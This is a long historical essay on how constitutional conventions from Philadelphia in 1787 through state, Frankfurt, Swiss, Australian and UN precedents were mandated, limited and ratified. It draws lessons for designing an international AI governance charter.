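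This left the doubtful states relying on a promise that nobody could enforce. New York and Virginia petitioned for a second convention with no limits on its subject. Madison, by then a member of the new House of Representatives, did not want to reopen the whole structure of government, so he introduced amendments in June 1789. Ten of them became the Bill of Rights in December 1791, and the calls for another convention died away. Congress kept the promise partly because the people who had accepted it could still threaten a second convention. A government that joined an AI charter on the promise of later changes would want to be able to make a similar threat.

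### The two states left outside

The new government began work on 4 March 1789 with eleven states. North Carolina's convention had refused to ratify in August 1788, by 184 votes to 84, and a second convention reversed that decision fifteen months later.

Rhode Island held out longer. Its legislature put the Constitution to the voters in town meetings on 24 March 1788 instead of calling a convention, and they rejected it by 2,714 to 238. Many Federalists boycotted the vote, so the count exaggerates the opposition. CSAC's *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (2023) lists eight votes against calling a convention between November 1787 and October 1789.

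Once the new government existed, staying out of it became expensive. Rhode Island's ships faced the duties that Congress charged on foreign vessels, and in August 1789 Providence and Newport, its main ports, asked for an exemption. The legislature made a similar request in September. In January 1790 the governor broke a tie in the upper house to call a convention, which met in March and adjourned without deciding. On 18 May the United States Senate passed a bill discriminating against Rhode Island's trade. The convention met again a week later and ratified the Constitution by a margin of two votes.

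Trade pressure was probably only part of the explanation. The party in power had opposed the Constitution while it was paying off the state's war debt in depreciated paper money, and it had finished by September 1789. But the timing of the Senate bill suggests that trade pressure mattered too.

Rhode Island was legally free to stay out, but it was a very small state that depended on trade, and its neighbours had all joined. If an AI agreement began without the United States or China, the holdout would instead have a larger economy than most of the members put together.

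### Was any of this legal?

Slade Mendenhall's *Was Washington's First Term Legitimate?* (2022) describes two accounts of the founding that law professors often present. In the formal account, the convention met under the authority of the Articles and amended them. In the realist account, which Mendenhall calls the standard view today, the founders abandoned the Articles. The dispute is over whether the delegates had the authority to write a new constitution, and whether nine conventions could lawfully do what the Articles reserved to thirteen legislatures.

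In *The Federalist 40*, a newspaper essay of January 1788, Madison answered the accusation that the convention had exceeded its authority. Congress had asked for alterations and new provisions that would make the federal constitution adequate. Madison argued that the delegates could therefore change old articles, add new ones and change the title, and that anyone who said they had gone too far should show where alteration stops and replacement begins. If revision could not make the Articles adequate, then the instruction to revise them conflicted with the instruction to produce an adequate government. In that case, he argued, the delegates should put adequate government first, because revision was only a means to it. He also pointed out that the convention had only given advice, and that its text had no force until the states approved it.

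Michael Farris, a constitutional lawyer, similarly treats the Constitution as a package of amendments with a new name in *Was the Constitution Illegally Adopted?* (2011). He lists provisions that it kept from the Articles of Confederation, such as the duty of common defence and the rights of people who move between states. This argument is rather strained, because the convention replaced a single Congress with a president, federal courts and a two-chamber legislature whose laws applied directly to individuals, and most people would call that a new constitution.

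A better argument rests on who gave the delegates their orders. Robert Natelson, in *Yes, the Constitution was adopted legally*, denies that Congress's February resolution called the convention. Farris, in *Defying conventional wisdom* (2017), also traces the process to the states. The record supports them, because six states had already appointed delegates, and Congress offered only its "opinion" that a convention was expedient. For a state with broad instructions, the limit to revising the Articles may never have applied. This is harder to argue for Connecticut, which copied the limit into its own act, or for Delaware, which had forbidden one of the changes that the convention made. Delaware's voters might have complained that their delegates had disobeyed, but their convention was the first to ratify, and its vote was unanimous.

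This accusation is fairly weak. The delegates stretched some of their commissions, but they only made a proposal, and each state could refuse it.

The critics have the better case on ratification by nine states. In *The Founding Revisited*, Klarman (2011) calls the convention illegal because Article XIII required amendments to come from Congress and be ratified by all thirteen states. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal also hold that the founders broke the existing law. According to Farris, the two use this claim to justify constitutional changes made outside the official amendment procedure during Reconstruction and in the twentieth century.

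Madison admitted in *The Federalist 40* that the convention had departed from its commission on ratification. Broad instructions from the states cannot justify the departure, since Delaware's act and the Annapolis plan both required a report to Congress, and the Annapolis plan also required confirmation by every legislature. Madison dismissed the objection because hardly anyone had pressed it and because it was absurd to let one-sixtieth of the American people overrule the rest. That is a good reason to dislike the unanimity rule, but the states had agreed to it. Critics also soon pressed the objection. Kaminski reports that Anti-Federalists attacked the procedure "strongly and repeatedly", and the young John Quincy Adams called it "an open and bare-faced violation" of a solemn engagement.

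Farris replies that each state legislature consented to the new procedure, including the nine-state rule, when it called a ratifying convention, which it had to do to put the plan before the people. If all thirteen legislatures consented, Article XIII was satisfied before any convention voted. He adds that Congress approved the plan unanimously.

The argument has some force for the twelve states that called conventions before the new government began. A legislature that arranges an election under a new rule has at least gone along with it, though it has not clearly given up its right to insist on unanimity. But Congress deliberately withheld its approval, and the argument fails for Rhode Island. Farris counts the state's town meetings of March 1788, which voted on the Constitution by referendum, as a form of ratifying convention. Rhode Island's lower house had rejected a real convention by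 43 to 15 on 29 February, one day before the legislature ordered the referendum. CSAC notes that Federalists opposed the referendum partly because it went against the express wishes of the Philadelphia Convention and Congress. A legislature that refused the new procedure can hardly be said to have approved it, and Farris accepts that the critics would be right if even one legislature had withheld its consent.

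**The broken treaty.** Madison had another defence, which does not depend on Rhode Island's consent. He set it out in *The Federalist 43*, five days after the earlier essay, and it has four steps:

1. In many states only the legislature had ratified the Articles, so they had no higher standing than a league or treaty between independent states.
2. In a treaty, every article is a condition of all the others.
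3. If one party breaches any article, the others are therefore free to declare the whole treaty void.
4. The states had committed many serious breaches, so none of them could insist on the unanimity rule.

Scholars dispute the first step. Akhil Amar's *Five Grand Narratives* (2026) supports it, arguing that the former colonies became independent even of one another and that the "perpetual Union" of the Articles was a union of sovereign states. Green (2020, *Michigan Law Review*) disagrees, arguing that the states and the United States came into being together and depended on each other from the start, and that the story in which the states came first grew out of misleading debates during ratification. Historians may prefer Green's version, but the Anti-Federalists could not credibly use it against Madison, since many of them also regarded the Articles as a kind of treaty.

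Even if the Articles were a treaty, Madison's rule about breach makes leaving very easy. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the breach must be material, and the other parties must all agree before they can end a multilateral treaty over it. By that standard, the eleven states would have needed North Carolina's agreement to end the Articles, even if Rhode Island was the only defaulter. Madison's rule would also be dangerous in an AI agreement, because a government that wanted to resume a prohibited training run could look for another member's late report or missed inspection and declare itself free.

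Madison also did not cite any declaration by a state that the Articles were void, and the convention had sent its text through Congress and the legislatures as though the Articles were still in force. These facts make the breach argument look like a justification devised afterwards, though it is the best legal defence available. Madison himself offered it only in case it should "unhappily be necessary".

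In *The Federalist 43*, Madison first appealed to necessity, arguing from self-preservation that the safety and happiness of society come before any institution. Kay's *The Illegality of the Constitution* opens with a similar remark Randolph made in 1787, that there are great seasons when "persons with limited powers are justified in exceeding them". This moral argument may appeal to people who fear a catastrophe from AI, but it doesn't help them tell a real emergency from one claimed for convenience. The safeguard in 1787 was that the delegates had to persuade elected conventions in state after state, and they nearly failed in several.

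The state ratifying conventions had good authority to commit their own states, which is why the Constitution bound New York after 26 July 1788, but New York's convention had no obvious authority to release the state from what it had promised Rhode Island. Rhode Island and North Carolina therefore had a real legal grievance when the union they belonged to ended in March 1789 without their agreement. Both states gave up the complaint by ratifying, Rhode Island eleven days after the Senate voted to restrict its trade.

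## What did the American states learn about controlling a convention?

The Philadelphia delegates exceeded some of their instructions, and the states accepted the result anyway. But one convention, held in unusual circumstances, is weak evidence of what conventions usually do. The law professor Sanford Levinson writes in *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism* that the American states have held more than 230 conventions on their own constitutions. Snider adds that scholars disagree on the total, partly because they disagree about what counts as a convention. Courts have ruled on what delegates could do at several of these conventions, but no court did so in 1787.

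### Keeping legislators out of the drafting

The earliest state constitutions came from whatever body was available. A New Hampshire congress met at Exeter on 21 December 1775, finished a constitution on 5 January and did not submit it to the people. Pennsylvania chose delegates specially in July 1776, and they began work a week later with Benjamin Franklin presiding, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*.

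The Massachusetts legislature asked the towns to let it write a constitution. Nine towns objected that a legislature was the wrong body to write one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Concord Town Meeting Resolutions (October 21, 1776)*, Concord was the first to recommend a special convention instead.

The town of Concord argued in its resolution (*Concord Town Meeting Resolutions*, in The Founders' Constitution) that a constitution exists to secure people's rights against the government. Because the body that makes a constitution can also alter it, the town reasoned, a legislature that made one could alter any part that got in its way, and the people would have "no Security at all" against the legislature.

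The argument is weakest in claiming that whoever makes a constitution can also alter it. A legislature could write a constitution that only the voters can amend. But legislators would still decide what to put in front of the voters, and they could give themselves generous powers in the first draft.

Concord wanted the inhabitants to elect a convention, which would write a constitution and then adjourn for a short time so that the public could inspect the draft and comment on it. The town did not ask for a binding vote, which came later.

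The Massachusetts legislature drafted a constitution anyway, and the towns rejected it in 1778. Theophilus Parsons, a lawyer, wrote a long list of objections, two of which fit Concord's warning well. He argued that the draft did not define people's rights precisely enough to limit the legislature, and that it gave the executive too little authority and too little independence from the legislature.

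In November 1778 representatives of Berkshire County complained that if the drafters also had final approval of the constitution, they would become "greater than the people who send them" (quoted in William Partlett, *The American tradition of constituent power*, 2017). The following February the legislature asked the towns whether they wanted a new constitution. More than two-thirds of the towns replied, and a large majority of their inhabitants wanted one written by specially authorised delegates. The legislature then recommended that the towns elect a convention "for the sole purpose of framing a new Constitution". That convention met in 1779–80 and submitted its text to the town meetings for approval.

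Some modern evidence suggests that legislators favour their own institution when they write constitutions. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Jon Elster (1995) looked at Eastern Europe after 1989, where every constituent assembly was also the ordinary legislature. If these assemblies were protecting their own power, they should have kept presidents and courts weak. Presidents were weak everywhere except in Poland, where talks between the old regime and the opposition had created the office before the assembly met. Czech deputies gave themselves immunity from prosecution so broad that it covered traffic penalties. But constitutional courts were quite strong in most of these countries, which is hard to explain by self-interest. The region also had no specially elected convention for comparison, so Elster's evidence shows that legislators can be self-serving but not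 that separate delegates would have done better.

Concord's rule also separates institutions but not the people in them, so a delegate can leave the convention and take office under the constitution he helped write, as Washington and Madison did. The rule is even harder to apply to a charter for AI, because governments would normally both write the charter and have to obey it.

### Limits set before and after the drafting

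Even delegates who are independent of the legislature face limits, which Elster divides into two kinds. Upstream constraints, such as a mandate, come from those who call the convention and those who select its members, and they apply before it starts work. Downstream constraints come from the need for ratification. Delegates who know that voters or legislatures must approve the text have to consider what those voters or legislatures will accept.

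Elster thinks upstream constraints often fail. Many members of the French assembly of 1789 arrived with instructions to give the king an absolute veto and to keep the three estates (clergy, nobility and everyone else) voting separately. The assembly disregarded both. In western Germany after the Second World War, the occupying Allies wanted a weak central government and a referendum on the new constitution. The German drafters resisted some of the instructions on decentralisation. They also persuaded the Allies to drop the referendum by arguing that it would give the Communists a chance to spread propaganda, and the state legislatures ratified the text instead.

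According to Elster, people call a constituent assembly because the existing regime has failed, so the delegates see little reason to obey that regime's instructions. In a later chapter, he writes that such assemblies "believe themselves to be omnipotent once they come into being".

The German case, like Philadelphia, shows that downstream constraints can fail too. Those who call a convention usually also decide how ratification will work. Delegates who ignore their other instructions may also ignore the ratification rules and choose whichever ratifiers are most likely to approve.

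But Elster drew these examples from national assemblies at moments of crisis, when the authorities that had called them were weak or divided. An American state that calls a convention in normal times has a governor, a legislature and courts that keep working while the delegates meet, so the state conventions are a fairer test of whether a convention can be held to its mandate.

### Are the delegates the people?

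Delegates who wanted more power argued that the people are sovereign and can change their government as they please. Because the people are too numerous to meet in one place, they said, an elected convention stands in for them, and no legislature or court can limit it. At the Illinois convention of 1847, Onslow Peters likened the members to Louis XIV and told them, "We are the state."

Partlett traces this theory to Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, whose ideas guided the French assembly of 1789. Sieyès distinguished constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, from the powers that a constitution grants to parliaments, kings and courts. He thought an extraordinary assembly could exercise all of the nation's constituent power. The French assembly therefore governed as well as drafting a constitution, and it abolished the estates and the provinces before the new constitution was in place.

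American judges mostly applied the law of agency to conventions, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. In this view, the voters are the principal and the delegates are their agents, who have only the powers the voters give them. The voters can't give the delegates all their power, because then the delegates would be sovereign instead of the voters. So they give a convention the power to propose a constitution and keep the power to accept or reject it.

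South Carolina's judges had to choose between the two theories in 1834. A state convention had nullified the federal tariff and authorised the legislature to require oaths, and the legislature then made militia officers swear an oath to the state. When an officer challenged the requirement, the state's lawyer argued that no court could review the acts of a convention of the people. The judges rejected this argument, and one of them, Justice Johnson, observed that it would allow a convention to transfer South Carolinians' allegiance to "the grand Turk, or the Emperor of Russia".

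The theory that a convention's delegates are the people soon came back, with much worse results. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, supporters of secession called conventions across the South. In South Carolina, Mississippi, Florida, Alabama, Georgia and Louisiana, the delegates relied on this theory to take their states out of the Union without putting the decision to the voters. Some conventions then took over the government. The Texas convention removed Governor Sam Houston, who opposed secession. The Arkansas convention raised $2 million in war bonds and put a new constitution into force without a vote. The South Carolina convention set up an executive council, which declared martial law and began to confiscate property.

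Partlett accepts that secession and war would probably have come without the conventions. But the conventions sped up secession and denied its opponents a referendum they might have won in some states. One South Carolina secessionist admitted privately that ordinary people did not understand the cause and that the leaders would have to force them to follow.

### What the courts enforced

Pennsylvania's convention of 1872–73 best illustrates the limits American courts set on conventions, because its delegates overstepped in more than one way. The enabling act of April 1872 barred them from changing the state's bill of rights, but they proposed several changes to it. They also passed an ordinance naming five election commissioners and refused to submit the article on judges to a separate vote, although a third of the delegates had apparently demanded one, as the act allowed.

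The state's supreme court ruled on the last two matters in its *Wells v. Bain* opinion of 6 December 1873. The judges struck down the ordinance because the law that created the convention did not authorise it to appoint officials. They declined to order a separate vote on the judiciary article. According to a survey of cases in the Maryland State Archives, they reasoned that even if the convention had done wrong, only the people could correct it, by rejecting the constitution. Ten days later the voters approved the constitution, including the changes to the bill of rights that the enabling act had forbidden.

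The next year, in *Woods's Appeal*, the same court rejected a lower court's view that a convention, once properly called, had absolute power. The supreme court thought this would make the people powerless against their own agents and cited the secession conventions as proof. It held that the bill of rights reserved to the people themselves the right to change the government and made "no delegation of power to a convention".

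Other courts have ruled similarly. In 1905 Alabama's supreme court struck down a convention's ordinance creating a new courthouse, because voters had elected the delegates to write a constitution, not to pass local laws. New Mexico's judges stopped a convention from ordering the legislature to pay out money.

Kentucky is the exception. Its convention altered the new constitution in 1891, after the voters had approved it. This is about as serious a breach as a convention can commit short of skipping the vote, because the voters never accepted the altered text. The state's highest court let the changes stand in *Miller v. Johnson* (1892), over the dissent of Justice Bennett, who would have held them invalid. A court that rules after a constitution has taken effect is in a difficult position, because officials already hold their posts under it.

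| Court | What the convention did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1873 | Named election commissioners | The court struck down the ordinance |
| Pennsylvania, 1873 | Refused a separate vote on one article | The court left the matter to the voters |
| Kentucky, 1892 | Changed the text after the voters had approved it | The changes stood, over a dissent |
| Alabama, 1905 | Created a courthouse | The court struck down the ordinance |
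| Tennessee, 1975 | Proposed an amendment outside its mandate, which the voters ratified | The court upheld the amendment |

### Do limited conventions work?

A limited convention, which may deal only with named subjects, depends on its mandate more than any other kind. In 1833, the Massachusetts House of Representatives asked the state's supreme court for its opinion on the idea. The judges answered that if the people voted for a convention to consider one part of the constitution, the delegates would have no right to propose changes to the rest.

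Later courts mostly agreed. In 1945 Virginia's supreme court upheld an act that confined a convention to voting rules for members of the armed forces. New Jersey's 1947 enabling act was much looser. It let delegates propose any constitution they thought was in the public interest, as long as they left county boundaries alone, which they did. A limit like that is easy to obey because it removes one contentious subject and leaves delegates free to do the rest of their work. In Pennsylvania the forbidden subject was the bill of rights, which delegates rewriting a whole constitution were much more likely to want to change.

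Tennessee's courts have said most clearly what happens when delegates exceed their limits. In 1949 the state's supreme court held that voters limit a convention when they approve the act that calls it, and that the delegates get all their authority from that vote. In 1975 the court upheld an amendment that a convention had proposed outside its limits, because the voters had read and accepted the exact words when they ratified it.

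If a convention's delegates are the voters' agents, the voters can approve what the delegates did without permission, as any principal can. A limit on the convention's subject matter therefore has little force once the voters like the result. Someone who objects has to go to court before the vote or persuade the voters to reject the proposal.

Elster is therefore right that delegates often ignore those who send them, at least when drafting the text. The American states mostly got around this problem by protecting the final vote. Kentucky's highest court ruled in 1947 that the legislature could require a convention to submit its text to a referendum, and so prevent it from bypassing voters as the secession conventions had done. The lawsuit over five election commissioners arose from the same concern, because delegates who choose the people running the referendum have some control over whether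 their own work passes.

An AI convention would need the same protection but would have more trouble getting it. No international court has automatic authority over a body of delegates the way Pennsylvania's supreme court did. The governments that called the convention would have to keep control of the ratification procedure and agree in advance that the delegates could not change it.

### Who writes the limits?

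The two lessons are in tension. Concord wanted a convention because it did not trust the legislature to write its own limits. But the legislature usually writes the enabling act, so it can tell the convention to leave the legislature's privileges alone. Louisiana's supreme court said in 1901 that the people adopt such limits when they vote for the convention. That is rather generous to the legislature, because voters can only accept a convention with those limits or have no convention at all.

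A legislature can also refuse to call a convention. In 1841 Rhode Island still had its royal charter, which left power with wealthy landowners. After years of failed reform attempts, Thomas Dorr and his supporters held a "people's convention" without permission. The convention wrote a constitution and arranged elections, and by early 1842 the state had two governments.

The dispute reached the United States Supreme Court in *Luther v. Borden* (1849). Benjamin Hallett, arguing for Dorr's side, said that people who need the legislature's permission to change their government are not free. Daniel Webster replied that without a legal process nobody can tell whether a convention represents the people or only its strongest faction. The Court recognised the charter government as lawful. By then the question mattered less in practice, because the old legislature had authorised a convention, its constitution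 had taken effect in May 1843, and most of Dorr's supporters had accepted it.

Webster had the better legal argument, but Hallett had the better argument about power, since the legislature gave way only after an unauthorised convention had frightened it. Reformers in Connecticut had used a milder version of the same method, holding unofficial conventions in 1804 and 1814 until the legislature agreed to call an official one, which wrote a new constitution in 1818.

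According to Levinson, fourteen states now ask voters at fixed intervals whether they want a convention, so the legislature cannot keep the question off the ballot. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 was an early model.

Voters, however, keep rejecting conventions. The last state to revise its constitution was Rhode Island in 1986, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*. Michigan asks its voters every sixteen years whether to call a convention. They voted no in 1978, 1994 and 2010, in 2010 by 1,960,573 votes to 989,019, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*. They voted no again on 3 November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026), and will next be asked in 2042.

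Kelly House (2026) reported in *Michigan elections* that labour, business and advocacy groups had spent nearly $3 million against the proposal. They argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing the right to abortion that voters had added in 2022. Snider's account of conventions suggests another reason they opposed it. Well-funded groups have a lot of control over which proposals reach the ballot through an ordinary initiative, but any delegate to a convention can propose a reform by raising a hand.

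Michigan's voters overwhelmingly approved new restrictions on campaign finance on the same day they rejected a constitutional convention, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). They seem to have preferred a known change to a convention with an unpredictable result. A government deciding whether to join an AI convention might well feel the same, and a narrow mandate would help reassure it even if courts could not enforce every word.

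### Could anyone limit a national convention?

The same fear dominates the argument over a second national convention. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments if two-thirds of the states, now 34, apply for one. Congress has never called one. Any amendment a convention proposed would take effect only if three-quarters of the states, now 38, ratified it.

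It is hard even to say how close the states are to the 34 applications needed for a convention, because that depends on which applications can be counted together. Levinson, in *Reflections on the Possibility of a New Constitutional Convention*, gives the example of one state that wants a balanced-budget amendment and another that wants something else. Their applications add up only if requests for a convention don't have to match. The Constitution does not settle the matter, and each side has an incentive to choose the counting method that suits it.

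People who think a national convention could be limited can cite the state cases. In their view, if 34 states ask for a convention on the federal budget, the delegates are agents with authority to discuss only the budget. If the delegates proposed something else, thirteen states could still stop it by refusing to ratify. If state legislatures decide on ratification, a single chamber in each of those thirteen would be enough, since every state except Nebraska has two chambers and both must agree.

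The case on the other side starts with Article V, which does not explain how to choose delegates, how they would vote or who could enforce a limit. Madison raised much the same questions in 1787, asking how a convention would be formed, by what rule it would decide and what force its acts would have. He would have preferred to leave all proposals to Congress. Levinson doubts that Congress has the authority to write the missing rules, but can't name anyone else who clearly does. Delegates could also claim, as Peters did in Illinois, to be the people themselves. The only national convention so far replaced its own ratification rule, so a promise that 38 states must agree may not reassure everyone.

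The state cases are weaker evidence than they look that a national convention can be held to limits. Tennessee's voters approved one act with one set of limits, and a court was ready to interpret it. A national convention would rest on applications from 34 legislatures, possibly in different words and from different decades. The Supreme Court might also decline to intervene, as it did in *Luther v. Borden*, when it left politicians to decide whether Rhode Island had a republican government.

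The limit on subject matter would therefore probably be weak. The ratification threshold is a much stronger safeguard. A convention could announce a lower threshold, but Congress, the courts and the states would have to accept it, as nearly every state did in 1787. It is hard to imagine 38 states doing so today, let alone all 50.

Levinson wants a convention that is free to propose any change. He thinks members of Congress will never vote to reduce their own power, which is similar to Concord's argument in 1776. He says almost everyone he talks to is terrified of a "runaway" convention because they assume their political opponents would control it.

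The fear that a convention will exceed its mandate has a real basis under Article V, since an amendment that 38 states ratify also binds the other twelve. A country at an AI convention would be safer if the charter followed the ordinary rule that a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, because it could decline to ratify a text that went beyond the mandate.

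## What happened when separate states wrote a common charter?

Separate states have no common courts or voters to keep a convention to its task, and a state that dislikes the text can usually refuse to join. Even so, groups of states have tried several times since 1787 to write a common charter.

### Frankfurt and the governments that refused

Revolutions broke out across Europe in early 1848. In Germany, an unofficial preliminary parliament met in Frankfurt to prepare for a national assembly that would write a constitution for the whole country. Only two of the preliminary parliament's 521 members came from Austria, one of the two great powers in the German Confederation. On 1 May voters in the confederation's 38 states elected the national assembly. Its 585 members had a much better claim to represent the people than the Philadelphia delegates, whom state legislatures had chosen. They claimed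 the nation's constituent power for themselves, much as Sieyès would have recommended, and did not make their constitution depend on ratification by the states.

Governments that disliked the draft German constitution had little influence over it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Frankfurt Parliament*, Prussia's representative submitted amendments to protect the powers of the princes, but the assembly discussed two of them and did not change the draft. Austria gave itself a new constitution on 4 March 1849, and its leader, Prince Schwarzenberg, then declared the draft incompatible with Austrian law.

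The assembly adopted its constitution on 28 March and offered the Prussian king, Frederick William IV, the crown of the new empire. According to that week's Spectator, he replied on 3 April that he could not take it unless the other princes and free states agreed, and that each government should now examine the text for itself. His prime minister said, in a statement quoted by Friedrich Engels, then a journalist in Cologne, that the assembly's decision would bind only the states whose sovereigns had consented. Article VII of the American Constitution set out the same principle, but the Prussian government was demanding it after the assembly had finished.

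Twenty-eight states, 74% of the confederation, recognised the constitution on 14 April. This was a larger share than the nine states out of thirteen that the Americans had required. But neither Austria nor Prussia was among them, and on 28 April Prussia gave its final refusal, objecting to the constitution's revolutionary origin as well as its contents. Engels thought that if the assembly had acted with energy at the right time, it could by then have ordered the king's arrest. He may have been right, but the assembly had no army of its own, and it stopped meeting in Frankfurt at the end of May.

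The Frankfurt assembly is a discouraging precedent for the global citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang want. It had a mandate from voters across Germany, and the two strongest governments still ignored it. Private campaigners have started with even less support. In 1968, about 200 people met in Interlaken, Switzerland, and Wolfach, Germany, to begin work on a world constitution. Their movement eventually produced a Constitution for the Federation of Earth, which no government has put into force.

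### Switzerland and the use of force

Switzerland's cantons were nearly as independent as the German states. The Swiss government's *On the way to becoming a federal state (1815-1848)* explains that the Federal Pact of 1815 left them in charge of almost everything except foreign policy and parts of the military. Changing the pact required every canton's consent, and an attempt to replace it in 1832–33 failed for that reason, much as the American impost had failed in the 1780s.

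The Swiss overcame the unanimity rule by fighting a civil war. In 1845 seven conservative Catholic cantons formed an alliance, the Sonderbund, to defend their rights against the liberals. Two years later twelve cantons with liberal governments formed a majority in the Diet, the assembly of cantonal representatives. They declared the alliance unlawful, sent troops to break it up and began to revise the pact. The war lasted less than four weeks in November 1847 and killed about 100 people.

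Representatives of the cantons then drafted a federal constitution in under 50 days, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss constitution*. In the summer of 1848, 15½ cantons accepted it and 6½ rejected it (some cantons count as halves). Individual voters approved it by 145,584 to 54,320. On 12 September the Diet declared the constitution adopted, although the pact still required unanimity. The Swiss government now describes the decision as "a revolutionary act".

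Unlike the American founders, who left Rhode Island and North Carolina outside the union until they ratified, the Swiss majority also bound the cantons that opposed its constitution. The Swiss Federal Archives' *The Swiss state and its citizens after 1848* explains that the victorious cantons applied the constitution to every canton, and that the defeated ones at first resisted. Swiss Spectator's *12 September 1848 and the Swiss Constitution* adds that 3½ of the 6½ opposing cantons were then willing to join the majority. They could hardly consent freely, since most of the opponents had just lost a war.

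The victors did make concessions. They gave each canton two seats in a second chamber modeled on the American Senate, and the first seven-member government included two Catholics, though all seven were liberals. They were also lucky. France, Austria and Prussia had warned the Diet not to change the pact, but the revolutions of February and March 1848 kept them too busy to interfere.

The case shows that a majority can impose a charter on a minority it has defeated. No group of countries could defeat the United States or China and impose an AI agreement on them in this way.

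### Australia and the plan that began with the last step

The Australian colonies had no war to bring them together. Each governed itself under the British Crown, and many charged tariffs on their neighbours' goods. Union could bring freer trade and a common defence, but Kathleen Dermody, in *Papers on Parliament No. 30* (1997), writes that the public saw no immediate danger and took little interest.

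In 1891 the parliaments of the six Australian colonies and New Zealand appointed delegates to a convention in Sydney, which adopted a complete draft constitution. Each parliament was supposed to debate and adopt the draft, but no law required them to act. Governments changed, politicians obstructed the draft, especially in New South Wales, and it lapsed. Alfred Deakin, a leading supporter of federation from Victoria, compared it to the largest canoe Robinson Crusoe built, which he couldn't get into the water.

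John Quick, a lawyer and former politician, proposed a way around this in 1893 at a conference of federation supporters in Corowa. Each colony would pass an enabling act under which voters elected delegates to a new convention and later voted on the constitution it produced. Helen Irving, in *Papers on Parliament No. 32* (1998), thinks the plan's real originality was what Quick and his collaborator Robert Garran later described as "making statutory provision for the last step before the first step was taken", although it is usually remembered for involving the voters. Because the final vote was already provided for in law, it no longer depended on politicians staying interested after the convention ended.

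Quick drafted a model bill and spent most of 1894 lobbying for it. His most important convert was George Reid, who was about to become premier of New South Wales. Reid had obstructed the earlier movement, partly because he and its champion, Henry Parkes, detested each other. In early 1895 the colonies' premiers met in Hobart, agreed to the plan, and added a stage at which each parliament could suggest amendments.

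The Parliament of New South Wales' *Australasian Federation Enabling Act, 1895* set out the whole procedure:

1. The act would take effect only after two other colonies had passed laws to elect their own delegates.
2. Each colony would send ten delegates, whatever its population. In New South Wales the whole colony would vote as one district, and members of parliament could stand.
3. The convention would draft a constitution and then adjourn for 60 to 120 days while the colonial parliaments proposed amendments.
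4. The delegates would meet again, consider the amendments and adopt a final text.
5. The voters of New South Wales would accept or reject it. Acceptance required a majority and at least 50,000 votes in favour.
6. If two other colonies also accepted, the parliaments could ask the Queen to have the constitution enacted in London.

The first step is worth copying because a legislature that worries about committing itself while its rivals wait can pass a law that takes effect only after named countries pass similar ones. The third step resembles the pause for public comment that Concord had wanted in 1776, except that the comments came from legislators, who could suggest changes but could not stop the final vote.

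The plan still almost failed. Four colonies had passed enabling acts by March 1896, but they did not hold elections for another year. Queensland failed to pass one and sent no delegates. Western Australia's parliament chose its delegates itself. Irving points out that the premiers of both colonies faced hostile regions far from the capital and had good reason to fear a popular election. David Headon, in *Loading the Gun*, imagines a bookmaker offering odds of 20-1 on federation in 1892 and still 3-1 after the second convention finished its work in 1898.

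According to the Australian Constitution Centre (2023), New South Wales had set a minimum number of "yes" votes to approve the constitution because voting was voluntary and a low turnout might not represent the public. Anti-federalists in its parliament later had the minimum raised from 50,000 to 80,000. In June 1898 the colony voted in favour by 71,595 to 66,228, which was enough under the original rule but 8,405 votes short of the new minimum.

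A legislature that sets the ratification procedure in advance can still change it later. American courts had guarded against delegates changing the procedure, but in New South Wales the legislators changed it and made ratification harder. An AI convention would need protection against such changes by its member governments as well as its delegates.

Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania had all accepted the constitution by large majorities. But according to *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 2)*, an early legal history, federation "could not be real without New South Wales". Treaty lawyers might call the colony an indispensable party, a state without which an agreement cannot meet its threshold or achieve its purpose.

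Reid used this position to ask for better terms, and the premiers met in Melbourne at the end of January 1899 to negotiate them. They agreed that a simple majority of all members, instead of three-fifths, could settle a deadlock between the two houses of the federal parliament. They also put a ten-year limit on a clause that returned most customs revenue to the states, which New South Wales thought favoured poorer colonies at its expense. Menzies Virtual Museum's *Australian Events* records six amendments, including one that placed the capital in New South Wales. The premiers struck this last bargain in private, without the elected delegates, but it went back to the voters.

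The results come from the Australian Electoral Commission's *Federation Fact Sheet 1* (2011).

| Colony | 1898, yes–no | 1899, yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 71,595–66,228 | 107,420–82,741 |
| Victoria | 100,520–22,090 | 152,653–9,805 |
| South Australia | 35,800–17,320 | 65,990–17,053 |
| Tasmania | 11,797–2,716 | 13,437–791 |
| Queensland | No vote | 38,488–30,996 |

New South Wales had gone back to requiring a simple majority for the second vote, though the constitution would have met the 80,000-vote minimum this time anyway. Western Australia held out until July 1900, when it voted in favour by 44,800 to 19,691. By then the British Parliament had already enacted the constitution, and residents of the colony's eastern goldfields were trying to form a separate colony so that they could join. The new Commonwealth of Australia began on 1 January 1901.

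These votes left many people out. Women could vote only in South Australia and Western Australia, and Queensland and Western Australia excluded Indigenous people who did not own property. The Australian colonies could ask a higher legislature in London to turn their agreement into law, an advantage sovereign countries lack.

### San Francisco and the price of the great powers

The United Nations Charter is the closest precedent in scale. Its drafters had watched an earlier charter fail. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) explains that the League of Nations gave nearly every member a veto over its decisions. The United States never joined the League, because the treaty that created it won a majority in the Senate but not the required two-thirds.

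President Roosevelt involved Republican politicians early in planning a successor to the League of Nations. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China settled most of the draft UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944, before anyone else saw it. MacAskill calls the Charter almost wholly an American text. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough note by van der Merwe and Hadshar from the organisation that published MacAskill's plan, suggests that Britain contributed more than this implies. British officials let the Americans take the credit because it would help the Charter with American voters. MacAskill, van der Merwe and Hadshar agree that the other great powers had little input.

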